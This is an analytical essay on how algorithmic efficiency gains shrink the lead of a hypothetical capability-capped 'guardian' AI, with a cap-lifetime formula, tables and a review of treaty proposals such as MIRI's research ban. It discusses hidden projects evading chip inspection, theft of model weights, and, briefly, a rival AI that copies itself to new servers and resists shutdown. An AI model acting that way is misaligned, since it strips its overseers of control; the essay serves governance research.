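# Algorithmic efficiency and the lifetime of a capped guardian AI's lead

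## What a capped guardian is and why cheaper AI threatens it

A capped guardian is an AI system meant to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI, and its designers hold its own capability at a fixed level. Nobody has built one. The idea is one of several proposals for delaying dangerous AI. If people do not yet know how to make a vastly superhuman AI safe, a weaker AI might keep anyone from building one while they work on the problem. A rival is any project that could build an AI matching or exceeding the guardian. A hidden project is a rival that the guardian has not detected and that has only the computing power it can conceal.

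The cap stays fixed, but the computation needed to reach it falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI systems. A capability that first took an enormous data centre later takes a modest one. A guardian might begin far ahead of anything a hidden project could build and have equals some years later, even though it works as well as ever. A fixed cap therefore raises the questions of how long the lead will last and what anyone could do to lengthen it.

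### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An earlier version of the proposal appears in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), which called for a "mildly superhuman" system that would protect people from their own technology for a limited time. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran two AI companies, said he did not much like the idea. He proposed it because he thought nobody could halt technology, nobody knew how to build an AI that would keep its good intentions while improving itself without limit, and a restrained AI would be far easier to engineer.

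Goertzel's Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have powerful worldwide surveillance systems, online and off, and control a very large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against "rapidly" changing its own intelligence. It would have a mandate to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, and to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary, and suggested that people could launch the Nanny again if the hard problems were still unsolved by then. In his journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allowed for a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine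 intelligence, forever.

None of this sets an exact level. The comparison with apes is rough, and the rule about self-improvement limits how fast the Nanny improves, so a Nanny that grew slightly more intelligent every year would comply. Some readers still took the design to mean that the Nanny's intelligence would be frozen. Althaus's 2011 post *LINK* shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called jimrandomh thought that freezing an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard during a short period of development and testing. He thought it solved little for a system with full control of the world, because most of the safety problems of an uncapped AI would remain. He also asked how the Nanny could block threatening technologies and still prepare the way for its successor, which would itself be a threatening technology. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, suggested that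 the ban probably covered only unauthorised advances.

A fixed cap is therefore stricter than what Goertzel wrote, and the main reason to want one is control. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objected that Goertzel's system would still be superintelligent, which would bring back every control problem the Nanny was meant to postpone. He argued that a guardian need not be superintelligent, and that a great power could police the world with AI that is strong only at particular tasks. He conceded that the strategic lead from such systems would be temporary, perhaps lasting no longer than a year. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had a more basic doubt. According to a wiki entry on GreaterWrong, they argued that making a Nanny safe may require solving most of the problems of making an unrestrained AI safe. That dispute is about whether a guardian would behave well, but even a perfectly behaved guardian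 could lose its lead.

Goertzel considered that possibility. Critics had asked him how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself and stop it in time. He answered that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

The comparison works only while the gap stays wide. Unlike chimps, who never come close to building a human being, people can build something as intelligent as the guardian, because some of them have just done so. Building another would take resources that are hard to hide, which protects the guardian, but this protection weakens as the required resources shrink. The reply also compares the Nanny with unaided human minds, but the relevant comparison for the Nanny's task is with the best machine people could build out of its sight.

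One of Goertzel's arguments for building a Nanny was that advancing technology lets individuals and small groups do more damage with less money, education and intelligence, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop. The same argument applies equally to building a competitor to the Nanny. Elsewhere in the essay, he responded to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that any advanced AI would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this held for AIs competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would not be in that situation unless someone slipped past its defences and created a comparably powerful system.

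### Training compute and compute-equivalent gain

The shrinking resources can be measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the protein-structure model AlphaFold at about 10²⁰ FLOP and describes OpenAI's GPT-4 training run as the first to pass 10²⁵, a hundred thousand times as much.

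Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or data. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured it by picking a capability that an earlier system had and tracking how much less compute later methods needed to reach it. In the image-recognition task they chose, the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 over seven years. Their approach suits the study of capped guardians well, because a capped guardian's level is by definition a past capability.

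The size of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Davidson and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for techniques applied to a model after its main training. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it, and calculated the gain from the difference in training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain more generally as f(C), where the old method needs compute C to reach some performance and the new method needs C/f(C).

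Suppose the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP and a new one has a gain of 4, so it needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a further improvement with a gain of 5 combines fully with the first, the requirement drops to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the original. A hidden project that can conceal only that much compute could not have matched the original model before the two discoveries, but can now do so without acquiring more chips.

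Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, the C in brackets, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. When a gain is scale-dependent in this way, a factor measured on the largest models may overstate what a small project would get from the same idea.

A method that achieves an old result with a quarter of the compute makes any given budget perform like one four times as large. Researchers call this larger budget effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the example that if the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every year, effective compute doubles every year.

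### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a small model around these two readings. They were writing about companies, governments and the spread of dangerous capabilities, with no guardian AI in view, but the structure carries over. In their model the performance p of an AI system depends on the compute budget b through algorithmic efficiency:

p = fₐ(b)

The compute budget in turn depends on the money i that the developer invests, through the price performance of the hardware:

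b = fₕ(i)

Composing the two functions gives p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), the performance that a sum of money buys. Both functions rise over time because algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, so the same money buys more performance each year.

Progress has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less than before, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that an actor with a constant budget gets a better system. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects come from the same movement of the curve, which can be seen as a shift to the left (access) or upwards (performance).

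They took both terms, and much of the reasoning, from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* what would happen if AI systems came to need less data. Tucker and colleagues describe an improvement as a function g that makes an amount of data d as useful as a larger amount g(d) used to be, so performance goes from f(d) to f(g(d)). More data always helps in their model, so everyone's performance goes up. A smaller amount of data is also now as good as d used to be, so holders of less data can reach the old standard. With compute in place of data, and a gain of 4 at every scale, g(b) is 4b.

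In this model, the leader stays ahead when AI gets cheaper, because it uses the better methods too. An actor with more compute than another before an improvement still has more effective compute afterwards. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, who gain access to a new capability in that order. By the time the individual has it, the other two have moved on to much better systems.

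To get this result, Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that budgets stay constant, everyone learns of each improvement, and nobody has access to a model trained by someone else. When they relax the first two assumptions, the leader tends to do even better, because large companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their discoveries to themselves. Falling costs are therefore no great threat to an ordinary leader, which has moved on by the time followers reach its earlier position.

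### A leader under a ceiling

The exception, which decides the guardian's case, is what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where extra performance stops being worth much. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a voice interface that only has to recognise a short list of commands works no better for recognising rare words. At the ceiling, the leader gets little from further progress, so the performance effect fades. The access effect continues, so smaller actors keep catching up and the large investors slowly lose their advantage. Tucker and colleagues had made the same point about data, using facial recognition as their example.

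A capped guardian is a leading AI whose designers have limited its capabilities. It forgoes the performance effect, while the access effect still benefits everyone else. The table shows a hypothetical case in which training the guardian took 10²⁶ FLOP and a hidden project can conceal a thousandth of that. It assumes that every improvement reaches both sides and works equally well at every scale. All columns except the first show effective compute, which is the compute needed to get the same result with the methods available at the start.

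| Algorithmic efficiency, relative to the start | Hidden project with 10²³ FLOP | Capped guardian | Ordinary leader with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²³ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 100 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |
| 10,000 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10³⁰ |

The ordinary leader is a thousand times ahead of the hidden project in every row. The capped guardian's lead shrinks by a factor of ten with each row, and in the fourth row it is level with the hidden project. The number of years this takes depends on the starting ratio and the pace of progress.

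The last row shows one way the guardian is worse off than a company at a natural ceiling. No program can do better than reading every digit correctly, so a follower that catches up with the company can't pull ahead. The guardian's ceiling applies only to the guardian, so a hidden project that catches up can go on to surpass it, which is what the guardian was meant to prevent.

A rival AI could match the guardian's capability without matching its power. Goertzel's Nanny would still have its surveillance network and robots. Pilz and colleagues make a related point about companies defending against misuse. Even near a ceiling, an actor with a lot of computing power can run more copies of its model, or faster ones, than a small opponent can. How much this helps depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. They doubt, for instance, that even a very capable protein model could easily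 find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Equal capability would therefore end only one of the guardian's advantages, though in some fields that may have been the decisive one.

A cap can also weaken a guardian more than its position on a scale suggests. Tucker and colleagues, writing about commercial AI, point out that when a system succeeds at a task with probability p, the expected number of successes before its first failure is p/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore raises that number from 99 to 999. The same formula applies to a guardian if each hidden project is treated as a separate test with the same chance of success. A guardian that catches 99 in 100 projects can expect to stop 99 before it misses one, and a capped guardian may be unable to improve that rate to 999 in 1,000. The access effect also increases the number of groups able to try, so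 the first miss comes sooner even if the guardian's success rate holds steady, and that rate may well fall against more capable projects.

The closest thing to a capped guardian that Pilz and colleagues discuss is a coordinated pause, in which the leading developers stop training more capable models because the risks have become too great. They expect the access effect to continue during the pause, bringing dangerous models within reach of more and more actors. A long pause would therefore need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing resources, and they are not confident that even this would give full control. A guardian AI might watch more closely and react faster than the human regulators behind such a pause, but it would also face a growing number of actors able to develop dangerous models.

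### A cap on capability and a cap on compute

So far the cap has limited what the guardian can do. Designers could instead limit the compute used to train it. A guardian with this kind of cap may retrain with better methods as they appear, provided it stays within its compute budget, so it keeps the performance effect. The last column of the table, the ordinary leader on a constant 10²⁶ FLOP, describes such a guardian exactly, and its lead does not shrink.

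Two qualifications apply. First, a limit in FLOP fixes the guardian's b, while a hidden project's b grows as chips improve. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years. Over a decade, that would let a project with a constant income buy about 32 times as many operations. A compute-capped guardian's lead would shrink at that slower pace, unless the limit rose with the hardware. Second, most new methods help only a guardian that its operators retrain. If they train it once and leave it alone, it has a capability cap in practice, even if the rule limits only compute.

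A compute cap does not guarantee that a guardian stays controllable, which was the reason for wanting a cap. Turchin worried that nobody could control a guardian that was too intelligent. A limit on compute still lets the guardian's intelligence rise with every advance in algorithms, and after enough advances the cap may allow a system that its designers would never have agreed to at the outset.

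Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Unlike a guardian's cap, these limits would apply to many developers and rise in stages, but a guardian's designers would also have to work out how to measure capability.

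OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, as a measure of intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who was unsure that perplexity was the right metric. The commenter still thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is more doubtful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he values perplexity as a research tool but notes that it does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A guardian held to a fixed perplexity could therefore become more capable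 through reinforcement learning. It could also improve through the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied, which enhance a finished model without expensive retraining. A true capability cap would have to cover reinforcement learning and these techniques as well as perplexity.

Goertzel's rule against rapid self-improvement falls somewhere between a fixed capability and a fixed budget. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, his Nanny would have to double its effective compute annually to keep the same ratio over a hidden project with constant resources. His essay doesn't specify what rate counts as rapid, so it is unclear whether the rule would allow this.

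## How to estimate how long a fixed cap lasts

The cap lifetime, T, is the time until a hidden project can afford to match a capped guardian. An estimate of it needs four quantities:

- R, the training compute needed today to match the guardian
- B, the training compute a hidden project can use today
- g, the factor by which R falls each year as methods and data improve
- h, the factor by which B grows each year

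The formula below is a simple model worked out here, not a published result. After t years, matching the guardian takes R/gᵗ, and the hidden project has B × hᵗ. It catches up when the two are equal:

R / gᵗ = B × hᵗ

Multiplying both sides by gᵗ and dividing by B gives

(g × h)ᵗ = R / B

and taking logarithms gives the cap lifetime:

T = ln(R/B) / ln(g × h)

The formula applies when R is larger than B and g × h is larger than 1. If R is no larger than B, the lead is already gone. If R is larger than B but g × h is 1 or less, the project never catches up. T is the date when the project can afford the computation, but it would still need skilled people, data and knowledge of the new methods.

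*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) presents the closest published model to this one. It considers a developer who spends the same modest sum on training every year, such as 1,000 dollars. That developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year, a factor of 2.8 from better algorithms and 1.4 from better chips. The leading companies in the model stay ahead because they also raise their spending about 3.6-fold each year. If the leader were instead a capped guardian, the small developer would close a thousandfold gap in about five years.

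### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that matching the guardian takes 10²⁷ FLOP and a hidden project can use 10²⁴. Then R/B is 1,000, and ln(R/B) is about 6.9. If the project keeps the same chips and g is 3, T is 6.9 divided by ln 3, or 6.3 years.

The table gives T in years for other values. The values of g cover estimates from the 1.6 that Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size held constant, to the top estimate of 60 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The first row shows T if algorithmic progress stopped.

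| g | Same chips (h = 1) | Same yearly spending (h = 1.49) | Same share of new chips (h = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The two growth rates for h come from *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, updated in November 2026. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, a rate that suits a project with a steady income. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year. That rate suits a project that keeps diverting the same share of the chips sold, perhaps through a corrupt supplier.

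Hardware matters most when algorithms improve slowly. At a g of 1.5, continued access to better chips halves the cap's lifetime, from 17 years to 8.6. At a g of 60, it shortens the lifetime by only about two months. The first row also shows the limit of any policy aimed only at algorithms. Even if nobody found another algorithmic improvement, a project with constant spending would close a thousandfold gap in about 17 years, unless someone also stopped it from getting new chips.

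Uncertainty about g affects the cap's lifetime, T, much more than uncertainty about chip prices does. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.36 to 1.66 for the yearly gain, h. With g at 3, T therefore varies only from 4.9 to 4.3 years. MIRI's forecast for g is about 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. With h at 1, T is 10 years at the low end of that interval and 16 months at the high end.

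Past averages for h may also be a poor guide over a period as short as a cap's lifetime. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A guardian whose cap took effect just before a new generation of chips would lose its lead sooner than the average suggests.

### How much compute a project could hide

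The 10²⁴ FLOP in the example is a small amount. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. About 32 of them running at that rate for a year would perform 10²⁴ operations, though in practice a project might need two or three times as many chips. Forecasters who have thought about secret AI projects expect them to be far larger.

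Several of those forecasts concern Plan A, a proposed deal in which the United States and China would jointly track AI chips and slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's designers estimate inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the median estimate for a secret project at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Such a project could perform 10²⁷ operations in about eight days at peak speed, so the example's guardian would have no lead over it.

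Plan A is set some years ahead, in a world with many more chips, so a ratio is more informative than a count. Suppose a guardian's developers train it on every chip the inspectors can find, and a single hidden project trains on the 1.5 per cent they miss for the same length of time. R/B is then about 66. If g is 3 and the project gets no new chips, T is 3.8 years.

Evidence on chip smuggling suggests that the missing share could be larger. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. If one project held that share and the guardian's developers used the rest, R/B would be about 32 and T would be 3.2 years. But smuggled chips have many owners, and a hidden project would have to gather them without attracting attention. If the guardian had worldwide surveillance, B might be much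 smaller than either figure implies.

### Why a larger lead adds little time

Cutting R/B from 1,000 to 66 removes more than nine-tenths of the lead but only about two-fifths of the cap lifetime, because T depends on the logarithm of the lead. Multiplying the lead by ten adds ln 10 / ln(g × h) years, however large the lead was before. With h at 1, that is 5.7 years when g is 1.5, 2.1 years when g is 3, and about nine months when g is 20.

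Raising R tenfold means training a guardian with ten times the compute, which is expensive and also makes the guardian more capable and so harder to control. Cutting B tenfold means finding nine-tenths of the chips that inspectors have so far missed. Either change adds the same delay, and that delay is shorter when algorithms improve faster.

A fixed cap would fall far short of lasting for Goertzel's 200-year limit. For a thousandfold lead to survive that long, g × h would have to stay below about 1.035. Even if hidden projects never acquired another chip, R would have to take at least about 20 years to halve. If their chips improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, g would have to be below 0.7, so AI methods would have to get worse every year.

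No achievable lead could make up for faster progress. If g is 3 and h is 1, a cap would last 200 years only if R/B were about 10⁹⁵. A guardian meant to last for generations would therefore need almost complete control of both algorithms and chips, or a cap that somebody raises from time to time.

### When the pace is not constant

The formula assumes that g stays constant, but g could rise if AI systems take over AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises this possibility for treaties, and points out that better algorithms can go straight into the next training run. A thousandfold lead amounts to about ten halvings of R. At a g of 3, R halves about 1.6 times a year. If that rate doubled every year, the lead would last 2.4 years instead of 6.3.

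This could happen even if rivals used only the weaker AI systems the guardian allows. The capability of those systems may therefore affect g as much as the number of human researchers does.

The model also uses one g for every scale of training. If gains depend on scale, the gain at the guardian's level is the one that matters, because the hidden project has to reach that level. Suppose a new method cuts the compute tenfold for results that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a hundredfold for results that used to take 10²⁷. Someone who had tested it only on the smaller models would expect R to fall to 10²⁶, a hundred times B, but it would actually fall to 10²⁵, ten times B. If g were 3 from then on, the guardian would have about two years less than expected.

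Scale can also make a guardian's position look worse than it is. In their study of the origin of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues compared a current type of language model with an older design called the LSTM. The newer model's efficiency advantage grew by about 63 per cent a year because developers kept training larger models. Its advantage over a standard transformer, the design behind most modern language models, stayed at a factor of two.

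A guardian trained with current methods already has those gains, and its level is fixed. A hidden project using the same methods gains nothing more from them, so only new discoveries lower R. An estimate of g that includes the effect of models getting larger would make T too short.

#### A floor under the requirement

There may be a minimum compute, F, below which no method could reach the guardian's level. If F is above B and the project can't add chips, it never catches up, however fast algorithms improve. If its compute grows, reaching F takes ln(F/B) / ln h years, and the cap lasts for that time or the T from the original formula, whichever is longer.

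If B is 10²⁴, the floor is 10²⁵ and h is 1.49, getting enough chips takes 5.8 years. The floor therefore extends T to 5.8 years, from 4.6 if g is 3 and from 2.0 if g is 20. In both cases chips are the bottleneck, so tighter control of hardware would add more time than slower research.

#### Progress in jumps

A single discovery can suddenly cut R by a large factor. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 7.2 (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress in the field. If g were otherwise 3 and h were 1, another gain of 7.2 would shorten the cap's lifetime by 1.8 years, and a gain of 45.7 would shorten it by 3.5 years. A new method with a gain of 1,000 would end the example's lead as soon as a hidden project learned to use it.

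Jumps also make T harder to predict, even when the average pace is known. Suppose all progress came in tenfold jumps, which arrived at random but averaged out to a g of 3. A jump would come about every 2.1 years on average, and three would wipe out a thousandfold lead. The cap would still last 6.3 years on average, but it would have about a one in five chance of lasting less than half that long. An operator who wanted to be fairly sure of keeping the lead would have to plan for a much earlier date than the formula gives.

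### When a rival needs less than parity

T measures the time until a rival can match the guardian, but a weaker rival might be able to escape or defeat it. If a rival needs k times the compute required for parity, kR replaces R in the formula. With a g of 3, a rival that needed only a tenth of that compute would reduce T from 6.3 years to 4.2. The guardian's robots and larger supply of chips raise k. If a rival had to be well above parity to overcome them, k would be greater than 1 and the guardian would last longer.

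*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives two reasons to think k could be small. It discusses governments that want to restrain AI, but both reasons also apply to a guardian. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe itself might be good enough at AI research to develop a successor that could. A system able to copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown could also be extremely hard to remove once it escaped. In both cases, the guardian would have to stop the rival well before parity.

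Barnett also points out that running a model takes much less hardware than training one. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training may run on only a few. The cap lifetime applies only to projects that have to train their own system. A thief who copied the guardian's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would skip that step, and R would no longer provide any protection.

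How close a rival must come to parity depends partly on how people measure capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, distinguish measures with a maximum, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, from measures that can rise without limit, such as the length of the tasks it can complete. On a measure with a maximum, a developer with a fixed budget eventually comes close to the leaders even if the leaders' spending grows exponentially, but on many unlimited measures the gap never closes.

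Under their model of test errors, a large lead in compute might matter little for some tasks. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a project with a thousandth of the guardian's effective compute would make about three errors for each one the guardian makes. Three times as many errors might ruin a long operation in which every step has to work, but might matter much less to a project that can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

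A guardian's operators could work backwards from the time they need instead of choosing a value for k. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends this approach for an AI pause. It bases the idea on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The pause would limit AI to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two or three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The post recommends that margin because forecasts may be badly wrong and institutions may take a year to react. The limit would have to be lower than one that only ensured the allowed AI was itself safe, because more capable AI speeds up work on its successors.

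For a guardian, the same reasoning means subtracting from T the time needed to find and respond to a hidden project. If g is 60 and the project keeps the same chips, T is 1.7 years. Operators who needed a year to agree on a response would have to notice the danger within about eight months.

The main proposals for protecting a guardian's lead change different terms of the formula. Limits on algorithmic research would lower g, and controls on chips would lower B and h. A moving cap would raise R, and more resources for the guardian could raise k. Supporters of these proposals disagree about how large g is, how much of it reaches a project with as little compute as B, how far anyone could reduce g, and whether R has a floor.

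## The case for suppressing algorithmic research

A bigger lead or tighter controls on chips would make a fixed cap last longer, but neither does much to reduce g. Supporters of suppression reason that if the guardian's level can't rise and the compute needed to match it keeps falling, any limit on chips or training runs will eventually be too loose. They conclude that the only lasting remedy is to stop the research that causes the fall.

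This argument comes from work on treaties between governments, which did not consider a guardian AI. It carries over because a treaty that holds AI at a fixed level has the same weakness as a capped guardian. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that if new data centres were banned, AI companies would put the money and talent into better algorithms instead, and use them in their existing data centres. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, cites estimates that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about 43,000 dollars to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about 73 dollars. Cheaper computing accounts for part of that drop.

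Limiting compute does not necessarily slow the research either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits would slow algorithmic progress dramatically and recommends combining them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

### The MIRI treaty

The fullest statement of the case is a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would hold back superintelligence for decades if necessary. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

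The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train older models further, because anyone can already download many of them. Developers must report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, hand over their code and data for review, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.

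To enforce these limits, the coalition would move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. In a LessWrong post about the thresholds, MIRI's team said the list would probably include algorithms that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. A newer algorithm in a monitored run would show that somebody had broken the research ban.

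The team describes the thresholds as a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence. The treaty is safe only if 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build one with the old algorithms, and 10²² is too little even with new ones that somebody develops illegally. A guardian's designers would at least know how much compute their own system took.

The approved list would not bind a hidden project, since it trains where no inspector is looking, but the research ban would still affect it. Such a project can currently use discoveries that others publish. If nobody else made or published any, it would have to find every improvement itself.

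### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the treaty restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds of work, each of which would affect the cap lifetime in a different way, though some act on the same part of the formula.

| Restricted research | Effect on a guardian's lead |
|---|---|
| Training methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop | Raises g |
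| Methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the compute thresholds | Raises B, by letting a project combine chips it could not gather in one place |
| Better ways to manufacture AI chips | Raises h |
| More powerful or more efficient chip designs | Raises h, and makes a data centre easier to hide because it uses less electricity |

A ban on algorithmic research alone would not protect a guardian's lead from better chips, so a guardian that has to last for decades would need the hardware provisions too.

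A division of the treaty's technical body would sort all restricted research into two categories, controlled and banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available for review. Governments would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it. The article leaves the division to decide which projects belong in each category. The division could also redraw the boundaries as the field changed, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

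By contrast, Plan A, the rival proposal for a deal between the two countries, would require the data centres that train the most advanced systems to publish their architectures and training methods, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This exemption would spare much useful work, but officials would have to predict where an idea will lead. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested the design mainly on translation. An official reading it that year could reasonably have classed it as work on a specific application.

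The article's wording also leaves a gap, because it covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed but not small improvements that add up to a large reduction. Twelve monthly gains of about 10 per cent each multiply to a threefold gain over a year, though none is dramatic on its own. The drafters' notes say that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A guardian would need this broader version, because a threefold gain shrinks its lead by the same amount whether it comes from one large improvement or many small ones.

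### Why the drafters want a ban

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They call their case descriptive. AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so if only one is limited, the other can still drive progress. Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's four authors, adds data as a separate input in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He argues that a lasting halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data together, so that advances in one do not cancel out limits on another.

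The drafters' most basic worry is the steady fall in R. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of cluster they monitor by the same factor each year, until they were monitoring ordinary consumer computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could do that, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

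They also worry about sudden jumps, because a discovery on the scale of the transformer might give almost no warning that the treaty was becoming unstable, whereas steady progress would give plenty. Another fear is that some approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, could succeed with far less compute. The treaty therefore allows the coalition to restrict other lines of research, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

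To show that large gains remain possible, they point out that humans learn from much less data than current models do. A person becomes fluent in a language after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a language model. Since brains already learn this way, the comparison is good evidence that far more data-efficient learning is possible. It is weaker evidence about R, which counts operations, because a learner could need little data and still perform an enormous amount of computation on each piece. The comparison also doesn't show how long researchers would take to find such a method.

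*Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls better algorithms "just as deadly as better hardware". It argues that if people could train powerful AI on widely available computers, the measures needed to stop them would be more onerous and would fail sooner. On this view, banning some research now would avoid much harsher controls later.

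### Lowering the compute ceiling instead

An alternative is to let research continue and lower the limit on compute to compensate. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed this in a March 2023 essay for TIME. He called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms became more efficient. The essay does not ask for a ban on research.

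A draft treaty that predates MIRI's takes a similar approach. It bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulates those above 10²¹, and requires governments to review the upper limit at least once a year because dangerous AI will need less compute over time. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or makes AI more capable. These two kinds of advance correspond closely to the access effect and the performance effect. But no article restricts such improvements, so the yearly review has to compensate for them.

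In principle, a falling ceiling on compute can protect a lead forever. If the authorities cut the compute available to hidden projects by a factor of g every year, h is 1/g, so g × h is 1 and the projects never catch up. But the authorities would have to find and control ever smaller computers. The table starts from the MIRI treaty's limits and divides both by three each year.

| Years after the start | Ceiling on training (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100s) |
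|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

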